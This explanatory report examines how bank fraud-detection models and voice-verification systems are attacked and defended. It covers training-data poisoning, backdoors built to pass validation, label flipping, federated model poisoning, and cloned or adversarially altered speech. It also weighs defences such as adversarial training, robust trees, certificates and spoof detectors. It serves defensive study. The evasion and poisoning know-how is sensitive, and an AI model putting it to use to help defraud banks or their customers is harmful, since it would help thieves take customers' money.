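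Some of the totals aren't credible as bank losses. The most successful white-box attack took €45.5 million, or at least €3 million per victim, which suggests that the simulation didn't stop when an account was empty. Weekly retraining also appears dangerous in this thesis, perhaps because the attacker raised the stakes at each retraining. The cautious white-box attacker stole €8.7 million from the bank with a random forest when the bank retrained weekly, and €2.1 million when it retrained every two weeks, but the weekly schedule allowed twice as many increases in the same eight weeks.

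Biarese's *AdvBench* (2022–23) added five more evasion algorithms to the retraining loop. Four of them follow the surrogate's gradient. Attacks using these four generally stole less in the black-box tests, but the bank rarely detected them when it used a random forest or XGBoost. Biarese attributes this to their surrogate, a neural network, which rejected far more of the planned payments and left only a few convincing ones.

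The thesis also reverses the earlier ranking of detectors. The black-box attacks caused losses of at most €233,000 with the neural network, but up to €3.8 million each with the random forest and XGBoost. In the 2023 study, the random forest had been among the safest detectors and the neural network among the weakest. A bank therefore can't use these results to choose a type of model that resists poisoning, even though both studies came from one research group and used closely related methods.

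### Backdoors and altered labels

Gradual poisoning uses the thief's own payments to make larger thefts look normal. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts training examples that combine a chosen pattern, perhaps an unusual run of small purchases, with the wrong label. The trained model then gives the answer the attacker wants for any history containing that pattern, but otherwise behaves normally.

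*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) develops such an attack for models that read sequences of events, including transactions. It also covers the case where the bank checks the model by running it on a reserved sample and looking for changed answers. The attacker trains the model to keep its expected answers on that sample, so the model is very likely to pass. Comparing a new model with an older one is a weak defence against backdoors because ordinary test payments don't contain the hidden pattern.

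An outside fraudster would struggle to plant a backdoor, because the bank labels the training data and would label a fraud as genuine only if nobody caught it. An employee with access to that data, or a supplier who trains the model, could do it more easily.

The same people could also change labels directly. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), an attack on the training data of an insurance-fraud model cut recall from 88% to 47% and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. The attack randomly changed 5% of the labels, according to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance.

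Together with the reported F1-scores, which combine precision and recall, these figures imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% afterwards. The two tests therefore seem to have used different mixes of claims, which may explain part of the drop. The experiment doesn't show how easily an insider could change 5% of a bank's labels unnoticed. A bank can make this harder by logging every change and having a second investigator recheck a random sample, though this leaves its analysts less time for alerts.

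### Models that several banks train together

Banks can train a joint fraud model without sharing customer records. In federated learning, each bank trains a copy on its own payments and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them. A common method is a weighted average:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is bank *k*'s version of the model, nₖ its number of payments, and n the total for all banks.

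An ordinary fraudster can only poison the payments at one of the banks. Pooling dilutes the effect, because a hundred mislabelled frauds are a smaller share of all the members' payments than of one bank's. A corrupt member, or an intruder in its systems, can do much more by altering the model changes that the member sends. Researchers call this model poisoning.

Suppose five banks of equal size propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −6.0 to one of the model's parameters, and the last value is false. Averaging them gives −0.4, so the false value reverses the direction of the change. Taking the median instead gives 1.0, the same as without the false value. Combining changes with a method that resists extreme values, such as the median, is called robust aggregation.

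*Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), a thesis about search engines, reviews the research on both kinds of attack. Model poisoning has been more successful than data poisoning, which has had limited success against robust aggregation. Some model-poisoning attacks target particular robust rules, for instance by sending false values that don't stand out. These findings don't show how often either attack would succeed against banks, whose customers and frauds vary in different ways from search users.

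Robust aggregation can also discard legitimate information. If a new scam reaches one bank first, that bank's changes will differ sharply from those of the other four, and taking the median may exclude them until the scam has spread.

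## Which defences make transaction models harder to evade?

A bank could prevent fraudsters from influencing its model by removing every feature they can change. Kireev and colleagues used this approach as a baseline to judge other defences. For the IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments, they assumed a fraudster could change the card type, email domain and device type. Removing those three features reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would score 50%. For home-loan applications, where applicants could influence 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not much better than guessing.

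A more complicated defence is only worth having if it is more accurate than deleting the features a thief can change. It has to let the model learn from the amount, the time or the device without letting a thief exploit what it has learned. Deleting features also protects a bank only if the bank correctly identifies which features thieves can't change. A gang can recruit someone with an old account, for example, so account age is not as unchangeable as it looks.

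### Training on the worst allowed change

In adversarial training, the bank attacks its own model during training and teaches it the correct labels of the attacked records. It looks for the parameters θ that keep the error J low even after the worst change an attacker could make:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ(xᵢ)} J(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a record, yᵢ its correct label, and Δ(xᵢ) the set of changes the attacker could make to it. Suppose a theft of €900 scores 0.80 and the same theft at €300 scores 0.40. The inner maximisation selects the €300 version, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model until that version scores higher. The attack must then be repeated, because the adjusted model may have a different weak spot.

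Zeng and colleagues compared this with two other defences in FraudBench. The table shows PR-AUC under attack. On the first three datasets, the attack on the neural network repaired each record and changed only mutable features.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble (attack not stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
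| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training tripled PR-AUC under attack on Lending Club, from 0.105 to 0.316. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were about as large as the variation between the three training runs, and there was no gain on the European cards dataset.

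The Lending Club result is almost too good, because the trained network did slightly better under attack than the undefended network did without one. Adversarial training may have produced a better model, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how it performs on unaltered loans. The network may instead have learned to infer the correct label from the alteration itself, since the attack makes good loans look riskier and bad ones look safer. That wouldn't help against real applicants.

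The test also used the same attack, with the same budget, as the training. It therefore doesn't measure how well the network would resist other attacks, which thieves are free to choose.

Baviskar found a much smaller effect in the credit-default study. Adversarial training raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack, and from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack. The attack lowered the area by 0.077 with or without adversarial training, so the training made the model a little better in general but, by this measure, no more robust.

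### Why this is awkward for decision trees

A neural network can learn from an attacked record by shifting all its parameters slightly, but a decision tree has no parameters that can be shifted this way. The training algorithm builds the tree by trying many possible questions, such as "is the amount above €500?", and keeping the one that best separates fraud from genuine payments.

Finding the worst change is also harder, because there is no gradient to follow. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that an exact search can take up to an hour for a single record. At that speed, one round of attacks on 2,000 frauds would take 83 days on one machine. Training against faster attacks can make the model more vulnerable to other kinds. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against attacks that changed few features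 left the model weaker against attacks that made small changes to many.

A bank can still attack a finished tree model by trial and error, add the successful attacks to its training data, and retrain it. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, did this with Square Attack on data about phishing addresses and network intrusions. They measured accuracy averaged over attack budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. On the phishing data, retraining raised this average for XGBoost from 0.372 to 0.755, but lowered it for a random forest from 0.769 to 0.720. They suggest that the attacks used in training were too strong for a model that was already fairly robust.

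The study gives another example of how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and watching the score. A tree model's score usually doesn't move under such a small change, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. Undefended XGBoost averaged 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack.

### Carrying a change through to the aggregated features

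The best evidence on card fraud comes from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) used about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Their model was a set of boosted trees, and experts had designed about 250 of its features for a production system.

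The simulated thief could change only raw details: the amount, time, card, location and network connection. The researchers worked out how each change would affect the aggregated features. Some of these effects are simple to calculate. If the thief cuts the payment from Ana's account from €900 to €90, the 24-hour sum falls from €1,050 to €240 and the mean from €262.50 to €60, while the count stays at 4. If the thief switches to another stolen card, the card's count restarts at 1.

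Changing a payment's time is harder, because other payments then enter or leave the 24-hour window. Recalculating every window during training would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimated the new values. For a busy merchant, they looked up the feature's average value at the new hour. For a card with few payments, they used a model trained on payments they had shifted by between a minute and a week. They dropped the features they couldn't estimate well, which didn't significantly harm the detector's performance.

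Each change had a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts, and all the changes together cost 100 points.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network connection | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

In each round, the researchers attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, trained the model further on the results, and attacked it again. They judged the model by the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, roughly the range a bank could use.

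Moderate attacks lowered the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the strongest attacks lowered it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage. Without an attack, the adversarially trained models performed 4% to 7% worse than the undefended one. The chosen settings had lowered performance by only about 1% on the validation data used for tuning, so a bank that relied on that data would have underestimated the drop.

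Melo and colleagues tested the models on fraud from later weeks, but altered it in the same ways as in training. A model trained on attacks limited to 30 points, too few to replace a card, resisted small attacks better than models trained on larger attacks. The gain therefore depends on guessing roughly what thieves will do. For example, none of the simulated thieves padded a card's history with small purchases. The method also appears to update only the features of the altered payment, not those of the card's later payments.

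### Trees built for the worst case

A bank can account for the attacker as the training algorithm chooses each split in a decision tree, instead of attacking the finished tree. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a general way to do this for single and boosted trees.

Suppose the training data contain 100 frauds and 100 genuine payments. 90 of the frauds and 10 of the genuine payments are above €500, while 80 of the frauds and 20 of the genuine payments go to an account less than 30 days old. A common way to rate a question is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of frauds in a group. The algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups the question creates, weighted by their size, and a lower average is better.

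Now suppose that thieves could bring 60 of the large frauds below €500, but could find an older receiving account for only five.

| Question | Impurity without an attack | Impurity in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above €500? | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Is the payee's account under 30 days old? | 0.32 | 0.35 |

A robust decision tree would use the account to classify a transaction, where an ordinary tree would use the amount. The robust tree is worse at catching ordinary fraud at first, but its performance drops much less when thieves react.

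Chen and colleagues let the defender specify how hard each feature is for an attacker to raise and to lower. On a dataset of malicious links posted on Twitter, their best model was 10.6 times as hard to evade as an ordinarily trained one. Across the 19 robust models they trained, assuming a more powerful attacker generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms but didn't always make the model more robust, so a bank can't just assume that attackers can easily change every feature.

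Robust decision trees were slow to train at first. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents a method that trains them about a hundred times faster than the best earlier one. It has a setting that trades accuracy on ordinary users for robustness against attackers. None of these three studies tested the trees on a bank's payments.

### Proving that no allowed change works

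A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate does prove it, for a given record and a given set of changes. With a sum of trees, one simple certificate takes the lowest value each tree could return after any allowed change:

f(x + δ) = Σₜ fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min_{δ′ ∈ Δ(x)} fₜ(x + δ′)

Suppose three trees give a fraudulent payment scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 1.2, and the bank flags any total above 0.6. If the lowest scores the thief can get from each tree with allowed changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the total can't fall below 0.7, so the payment will always be flagged. If the lowest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, they add up to 0.5, but this doesn't prove that the thief can evade the model, because there may be no single payment that gets the lowest score from all three trees at once.

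Such a proof covers only one payment, so the bank would have to repeat the check for each new fraud. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore trained models to obey rules that hold for every possible input. One rule, stability, limits how far the score can move, whatever value an easily changed feature takes. If the device type can shift the score by at most 0.15 and the bank's cut-off is 0.60, a payment that scores 0.80 stays above the cut-off whatever phone the thief claims to use. Another rule lets easily changed features influence borderline cases, but never reverse a confident fraud verdict.

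To train a model to obey a set of rules, a program searches for a pair of inputs on which the model breaks one. The model then learns to treat that pair correctly, and the search repeats until no such pair exists. A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter that obeyed five rules at once had a 5.4% lower detection rate than ordinary XGBoost and a 0.1% higher false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm increase is in percentage points, a bank with a million payments would get about 1,000 more false alarms, a tenth of what its analysts can handle.

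A certificate also depends on the bank's list of what a thief can change, and proves nothing about changes missing from that list.

### Scores that can only rise

A monotonic constraint can ensure that a larger payment to a new payee never lowers the fraud score, if everything else is equal. This rule is simple enough to explain to a regulator or a customer. Formally, if x and x′ differ only in feature j and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). Without the constraint, a few genuine payments in the training data may lead a model to score a €950 payment lower than a €900 one, and a thief could take more without being caught.

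Most of the evidence comes from research on malware detection, where attackers hide harmful code by adding harmless code to it. If a model adds up evidence, the harmless code can outweigh the harmful code. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two ways to prevent this. The detector can use only features that the attacker can hardly change, or it can use features that the attacker can only increase, with a score that never falls when those features increase.

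The second approach used to lower detection rates, because harmless features could not count in a program's favour. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) cite an earlier monotonic detector that lost about 13% in detection rate. Their design keeps the strongest sign of each kind of evidence instead of adding up all the signs. None of the five attack families they tried evaded it, and they report detection as good as the best ordinary detectors'.

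The same idea would have stopped Carl, the suspected mule in the account-network example, from lowering his score by paying Ana. If the model used the highest score among an account's neighbours instead of the average, Carl would score 0.70 before and after the payment. But the payment would double Ana's score from 0.15 to 0.30, whereas averaging raised it only to 0.225. Using the highest score prevents strong evidence from being diluted, even when it counts against a customer who merely received money from a stranger.

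Payments also differ from malware because a thief can raise or lower most features. For example, a thief can avoid a rule about large amounts by sending less. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an attack that could add or delete features evaded all four monotonic classifiers on all 3,416 malicious files, with at most 15 changes per file.

A bank can choose features that a thief can't easily lower by making extra payments. Extra payments can only raise the 24-hour count and sum, unless the thief waits for earlier payments to drop out of the window, but they can lower the mean. If the thief makes ten €1 purchases before taking €900 from Ana's account, the sum is €1,060 instead of €1,050, and the mean is about €76 instead of €262.50. A score that rises with the count and the sum, and ignores the mean, is much harder to evade with extra payments.

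The constraint also has to hold for real fraud. A €1 payment that tests a stolen card can be more suspicious than a €20 payment. A model that can never give a larger amount a lower score can't learn this from the amount, so it would miss some ordinary fraud.

### Clipping, ensembles and random choices

Clipping replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself before the data reaches the model. In FraudBench, the limit was three standard deviations from the mean. Clipping had no effect on Lending Club, because the attack moved each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely produced an extreme value. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping made the model perform worse under attack, probably because extreme values are often a sign of fraud. If the average payment is €100 and the standard deviation is €150, clipping at €550 makes payments of €900 and €9,000 look the same.

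The ensemble results in the FraudBench table are not comparable with the rest. The attack in the other columns needs a gradient, and the ensemble includes XGBoost, which has none. The figures also differ from Zeng and colleagues' separate Square Attack results for the ensemble. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network kept a PR-AUC of 0.412 when the attacker could change only mutable features, while the ensemble supposedly fell to 0.030, slightly worse than a random ranking. The attack on the ensemble probably didn't have the same limits. A bank can't conclude from this column that ensembles are fragile, or from the 0.794 on the European cards that they are robust.

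*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* describes a defence that trains ten classifiers, each on a different set of features, and randomly picks about a third of them for each decision. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 100% against a single classifier. Without the random selection, attacks succeeded 36% of the time, so nearly all the benefit came from the varied classifiers. The test used 600 invented records with ten features, and real payments are much more complicated.

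A bank could also randomise its cut-off. Suppose a bank that normally flags payments scoring 0.60 or more instead draws a random cut-off between 0.50 and 0.70 for each payment. A thief can no longer locate the limit with a few trials. However, a theft that scores 0.62, which the bank used to flag every time, now passes 40% of the time, which helps a thief who has many cards to try. A genuine payment that scores 0.58 is now flagged 40% of the time. Keeping a fixed cut-off secret avoids these side effects, and in the loan-default contest described earlier, secrecy about the model protected it far better than the choice of design did. Secrecy only works until someone leaks the details or learns them by trial and error.

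### Detecting the attack itself

A bank can keep its fraud model unchanged and add a second model to detect manipulation. Kapdi (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, trained a classifier to recognise which of ten types of attack had altered a payment in the IEEE-CIS dataset. Such a classifier learns the traces that known attack algorithms leave, which are absent when a person types a smaller amount into a payment form.

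Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a more general sign of an attack. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* describes a malware detector that outputs "uncertain" when its models disagree, on the theory that an attack rarely fools all of them equally. A bank would send uncertain payments to analysts, and disagreement over just 1% of genuine payments would fill their queue.

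Baviskar proposes monitoring the model's explanations, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a score, because they often shift before accuracy falls. Rajhans and Khawarev found that attacks too weak to change XGBoost's prediction still changed its explanations considerably. Both studies measured the shift by comparing the altered record with the original. A bank has no original version of a thief's payment, so it would have to look for changes in the average explanation, which a few dozen frauds a day would barely affect. The finding is perhaps more useful as a warning to analysts that a correct alert may come with a misleading explanation.

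Repeated attempts, such as the rapid card switching seen at Ant International, are probably easier to spot than altered records.

### Would the gains survive at a bank?

Robustness costs a bank something every day, while it pays off only when somebody attacks. The Feedzai results allow a rough estimate of when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a share q of all frauds are moderate attacks, which cost the undefended model 30% of its performance, and that the defended model performs 7% worse than the undefended one but loses nothing more under attack. The two are equally good when:

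1 − 0.30q = 0.93

This gives q ≈ 23%, or 13% with the smaller loss of 4%. If the share of frauds that involve an attempt to fool the model is below this break-even point, adversarial training would make the bank worse off. The estimate simplifies by treating the ROC measure as the share of frauds caught, and it overstates the defended model's performance because some attacks still work. For the strongest attacks, which left the undefended model no better than chance, the break-even share is only about 4% to 7%.

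If a bank reviews a fixed number of payments, a model that is harder to evade misses more ordinary frauds. The bank can lower the score cut-off to catch them, but this stops more genuine customers, as the defence against gradual poisoning did.

Thieves will also adapt to the defence, but experiments rarely account for this. Melo and colleagues identify this gap and would like to train a model before a real change in criminals' tactics, then test it on the fraud that followed. Until somebody does that, a measured gain shows only resistance to simulated thieves whose options the researchers chose.

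### Does a bank only need to make fraud unprofitable?

One could reply that a bank doesn't need a model that nobody can fool. It only needs to make fooling the model cost more than it brings in. Suppose each attempt costs the thief c, succeeds with probability p and then earns G. The expected profit per attempt is:

pG − c

Fraud stops paying when p falls below c/G. If a stolen card costs €20 and lasts for one attempt, the results are:

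| Share of attempts that pass | Profit per attempt, €90 theft | Profit per attempt, €900 theft |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | €5.20 | €232 |
| 14% | −€7.40 | €106 |
| 2% | −€18.20 | −€2 |

In simulation, the reinforcement-learning attack got 28% of payments past a random forest. A defence that halved that share would stop 86% of attempts, which makes small thefts unprofitable but hardly discourages large ones. The bank has to stop 78% of attempts to make a €90 theft unprofitable, and almost 98% for a €900 theft. The reply is therefore right about small payments but greatly overstates the effect on large ones, unless the model is far stricter with them.

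The calculation also shows why it helps to keep changing the model. Suppose a thief first wastes 300 cards, worth €6,000, on learning what passes. Earning this back would take more than 1,150 further attempts at €5.20 per attempt, compared with 26 at €232. The bank may well have retrained its model before the thief can make 1,150 attempts.

These figures depend on the thief's costs. If a card costs €2, or can be used for ten attempts, the bank has to stop almost 98% of the €90 thefts as well. The bank can also reduce G, the thief's gain from a successful attempt, instead of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for example by delaying a payment long enough to cancel it.

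Kireev and colleagues built their idea of a minimum profit into adversarial training. If the minimum is $100, the simulated attacker can spend up to $1,900 disguising a $2,000 fraud but only $100 disguising a $200 one, so training concentrates on the most costly frauds. At the same accuracy, profit-seeking attackers earned less against these models than against models trained with one fixed budget for every fraud. These models also resisted fixed-budget attackers about as well. On the home-loan data, profit-seeking attackers earned more against some models trained with a fixed budget than against an undefended model.

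## How well do voice checks withstand cloned and altered speech?

Some banks use speaker verification to check callers' identities, so a thief who phones may have to sound like the customer to get at their money. In one common set-up, described on HSBC's *Voice ID* page, the customer enrols by saying "My voice is my password" up to five times, then repeats the phrase on later calls instead of giving a security number. As with a face match, the system accepts the caller if the new sample is similar enough to the stored template. Other systems check the voice while the customer talks to an employee, so the customer doesn't have to say a set phrase.

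A good imitation of Ana can pass this comparison, so a bank can add a spoof detector, which judges whether speech is genuine or synthetic, whoever it resembles. The caller then has to pass both checks:

s_match ≥ τ_match and s_genuine ≥ τ_genuine

Suppose both thresholds are 0.60.

| Caller | Match with Ana | Judged genuine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 | 0.90 | Accepted |
| Ana on a bad line | 0.62 | 0.50 | Refused |
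| A stranger speaking normally | 0.20 | 0.95 | Refused |
| A poor clone of Ana | 0.70 | 0.30 | Refused |
| A better clone of Ana | 0.68 | 0.65 | Accepted |

### Replayed, cloned and altered voices

The oldest attack on voice checks is to play back a recording of the customer. Researchers got past early systems this way in the 1990s, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025). Replay works best against a fixed phrase, because a thief who has recorded the customer saying it once can reuse the recording.

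A thief can use a clone of Ana's voice to say things she has never said. Text-to-speech systems turn typed words into speech in her voice, while voice conversion makes the thief's speech sound like hers.

An adversarial change is much smaller. The attacker takes a recording and adds a disturbance that a listener hardly notices. The recording can be of the thief's own voice or a clone that already sounds like Ana. With a clone, the disturbance only has to fool the spoof detector.

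Human mimics are less of a problem. In a 2013 experiment described in Kamel and colleagues' survey, professional impersonators raised a verifier's false acceptance rate from 9.03% to only 11.61%. Relatives may do better. IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother* describes a BBC test in which a reporter's non-identical twin got past HSBC's check by imitating him.

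### How many clones does a verifier accept?

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a voice verifier against cloned speech. The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verifier's threshold so that it accepted 0.01% of ordinary impostors, then tested it on the clones.

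| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech system | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Second text-to-speech system | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

This verifier would accept one in 10,000 strangers using their own voices, but 8,270 in 10,000 clones from the second system.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The paper doesn't give the threshold it used, but it was probably about 0.58, since slightly more than half of the clones passed when their average score was 0.598 and slightly fewer than half passed when it was 0.558. Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.68, a bank would reject many real customers and still accept roughly half of the second system's clones.

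Hong and colleagues write that cloning can easily bypass "commercial" verification systems, but they didn't test one. They used a verifier with a published design and trained it on a public collection of celebrity interviews, not on phone calls or the Mandarin recordings used in the test. A bank's supplier might do better with more suitable data. The clones also reached the verifier as clean digital files, without passing through a phone line.

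The attacker in the experiment had 20 minutes of speech per victim, which is more than many customers have online. Some cloning systems need only half a minute to two minutes, but the experiment didn't measure how many clones pass with so little. A few minutes may be enough. In 2015, according to Kamel and colleagues' survey, verifiers accepted 80–90% of voices that researchers had cloned from that much speech. The survey also describes an attack that estimated a person's voice from a photograph of their face and often got past commercial systems, but gives no success rate.

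### Does a spoof detector catch the clones?

Hong and colleagues trained a spoof detector on clones of 30 speakers and tested it on ten others. It had an equal error rate of 0.83%, compared with 12.43% for an older method based on hand-designed features. But the test clones came from the same three cloning systems as the training clones. The rate rose to 24.84% on clones from eight unfamiliar systems, so the detector accepted about a quarter of the fakes and rejected about a quarter of the genuine recordings.

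The second test used only 157 genuine clips and 169 synthetic ones, or about 21 per cloning system. Sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 18% and 31%. Most of the synthetic clips came from systems that were closed or available only as demonstrations. Developers probably choose their best clips for a demonstration, which would make the test clips harder to detect than those in an average attack.

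Even a weak detector reduces the number of successful attacks. If 82.7% of clones pass the verifier and 24.84% of those also pass the detector, about 21% pass both. The two rates come from different clips, so this is only an illustration. A thief can also call again, and if each call were an independent attempt, three calls would give about an even chance of getting through at least once.

The harm to genuine customers could be much greater. Bank of Ireland's voice check handles about 11,000 calls a day, according to trade sources cited in Kamel and colleagues' survey. A detector would wrongly reject about 90 of those callers a day at an error rate of 0.83%, and about 2,700 at 24.84%. A bank could avoid this by loosening the detector's threshold, but it would then accept more than a quarter of the unfamiliar fakes.

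### A larger test of spoof detectors

ASVspoof is a series of public contests in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, in which 53 teams took part. The contest used recordings of almost 2,000 people reading aloud in English, made on their own equipment. The final test included 16 attacks that were absent from the training data, seven of them with adversarial changes.

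One part of the contest covered a whole telephone check, with verifier and spoof detector combined. The organisers ranked systems by a weighted sum of three error rates:

cost = 1.58 · (customers refused) + 0.16 · (strangers accepted) + 0.84 · (fakes accepted)

The best system had a cost of 0.07, equivalent to about 2.7% for each of the three error rates if they were equal. Its team could build on large speech models that others had trained on public recordings. Among teams restricted mainly to the contest's own data, the best cost was 0.28, equivalent to about 11%.

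These costs assume the best possible threshold, which the organisers found by using the correct answers. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. In the part of the contest that tested spoof detectors alone, the organisers also tried a threshold fixed in advance, at −log(1.90) ≈ −0.64. The leading detector's scores, apparently probabilities, were all between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every fake at this threshold.

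The remedy was to convert each score y to log(y / (1 − y)), which puts it on the scale the threshold was designed for. A score of 0.20 becomes −1.39, and the detector rejects the recording. A bank that buys a spoof detector could make the same mistake, and the supplier's published equal error rate would not reveal it.

Wang and colleagues then tested four of the top five detectors from the open contest on other collections of speech.

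| Test data | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, speech sent over phone and internet lines | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

All four detectors did worse on the fakes from 2015 than on the newer ones, even though the 2015 fakes are primitive by current standards. So improvements in cloning are only part of the problem, and the detectors had also learned features of one particular collection of recordings.

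In the contest, teams restricted to the supplied training data had the most trouble detecting fakes from an old system that joins together pieces of recorded speech. Some of the easiest fakes for them to detect came from modern cloning systems. For teams that used large pre-trained models, the old system's fakes were among the easiest to detect. The teams submitted their detectors in 2024, so the contest doesn't cover cloning systems released since then.

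These results also cast doubt on a more encouraging finding by Hong and colleagues. They report an equal error rate of 3.48% for their Mandarin-trained detector on the English phone and internet recordings from 2021. The leading ASVspoof 5 detectors had rates of 13% to 26% on a sample of the same recordings. It's hard to see why a detector trained on 30 speakers and three cloning systems should do so much better, so the conclusion that language matters little needs another test.

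### How much do small changes to the sound add?

An attacker with full access to a voice verifier can make it accept almost anyone. In one white-box experiment covered by Kamel and colleagues' survey, small changes to the audio raised the share of impostors accepted from 4.88% to 94.63%. A thief on the phone lacks that access, and such changes work less reliably when played aloud. Another attack succeeded 98% of the time with digital files but only 50% of the time when the researchers played the sound through the air, where echoes and the microphone distorted it.

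Attackers without access to a verifier's internals can query it repeatedly or practise on a surrogate model. One attack that relied on repeated queries succeeded more than 90% of the time but needed thousands of attempts per recording. Another that used only surrogates succeeded up to 89.3% of the time against commercial services, including Microsoft's.

Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, altered cloned speech to fool a verifier and a spoof detector together. They tested two verifiers, each paired with three detectors. Depending on the pair, the attack's success rate ranged from 30% to 97% on fakes from ASVspoof 2019 and from 66.5% to 100% on clones the researchers made themselves. The abstract's figure of 82% for combined systems is the result for one verifier with the toughest detector. With the other verifier, the success rate against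 the same detector was 30%.

The rates are lower because the attacker must fool both models, and changes strong enough to fool the toughest detector also weakened the clone's match to the customer's voice in the verifier. Combining the two models can therefore protect a bank better than either model's own error rate suggests.

The attack also succeeded 98% of the time against Microsoft's commercial verifier. That test didn't include a spoof detector, and the paper doesn't report how many unaltered clones the service would have accepted. Judging by the WeBank study, the service could have accepted a large share of them, so the alteration may have added little to the success rate.

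A bank could also limit attempts. The researchers allowed up to 300 tries per recording and don't report how many a typical success took. If it took dozens, locking the voice check after three failures would stop most of these attacks. Success rates also vary considerably between attacks and targets. Another group's earlier attack, which Kamel and colleagues cite for comparison, got past both Amazon's call-centre verifier and a spoof detector only 15.55% of the time.

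An unaltered voice clone is usually easier for a criminal to use than adversarially altered speech. It requires no knowledge of the bank's models, and it holds up better when played through a loudspeaker into a microphone because it imitates the overall sound of a voice rather than relying on tiny changes to the audio.

### What a phone line does to attack and detection

A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which preserves only frequencies below 4 kHz. That is enough to recognise a voice, but according to Kamel and colleagues' survey, cloning detectors often rely on traces above 8 kHz, which phone compression discards to save bandwidth.

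Wang and colleagues found, as expected, that detectors did worse on speech compressed at 8,000 samples a second than at 16,000, and worst on speech compressed by a neural network. The network rebuilds the sound at the other end in much the same way as a cloning system generates it, so a genuine call can contain traces that a detector treats as signs of a fake. If phone companies adopt this kind of compression, banks may have to retrain their detectors even if criminals don't change their methods.

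Phone lines can damage adversarial changes too. Kamel and colleagues warn that compression could weaken the attack on verifier and detector together, because it removes some of the altered frequencies. The attack had success rates of 99.5% and 100% over a simulated internet call, but those tests covered only the verifiers. They don't show whether the altered clones would still have fooled a spoof detector after compression, which was the purpose of altering them.

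A poor phone line therefore probably favours a thief with a good voice clone over one who relies on small alterations. It also hurts genuine customers, like Ana in the second row of the first table.

### Noise, new phrases and call data

Training on noisy speech is one of the few defences with a large measured benefit. When Hong and colleagues added noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, their detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training with simulated noise cut that to 2.55%, and also lowered the rate on clean speech to 0.53%. They tested this only on the three familiar cloning systems, so the result doesn't show whether noise training helps with unfamiliar ones.

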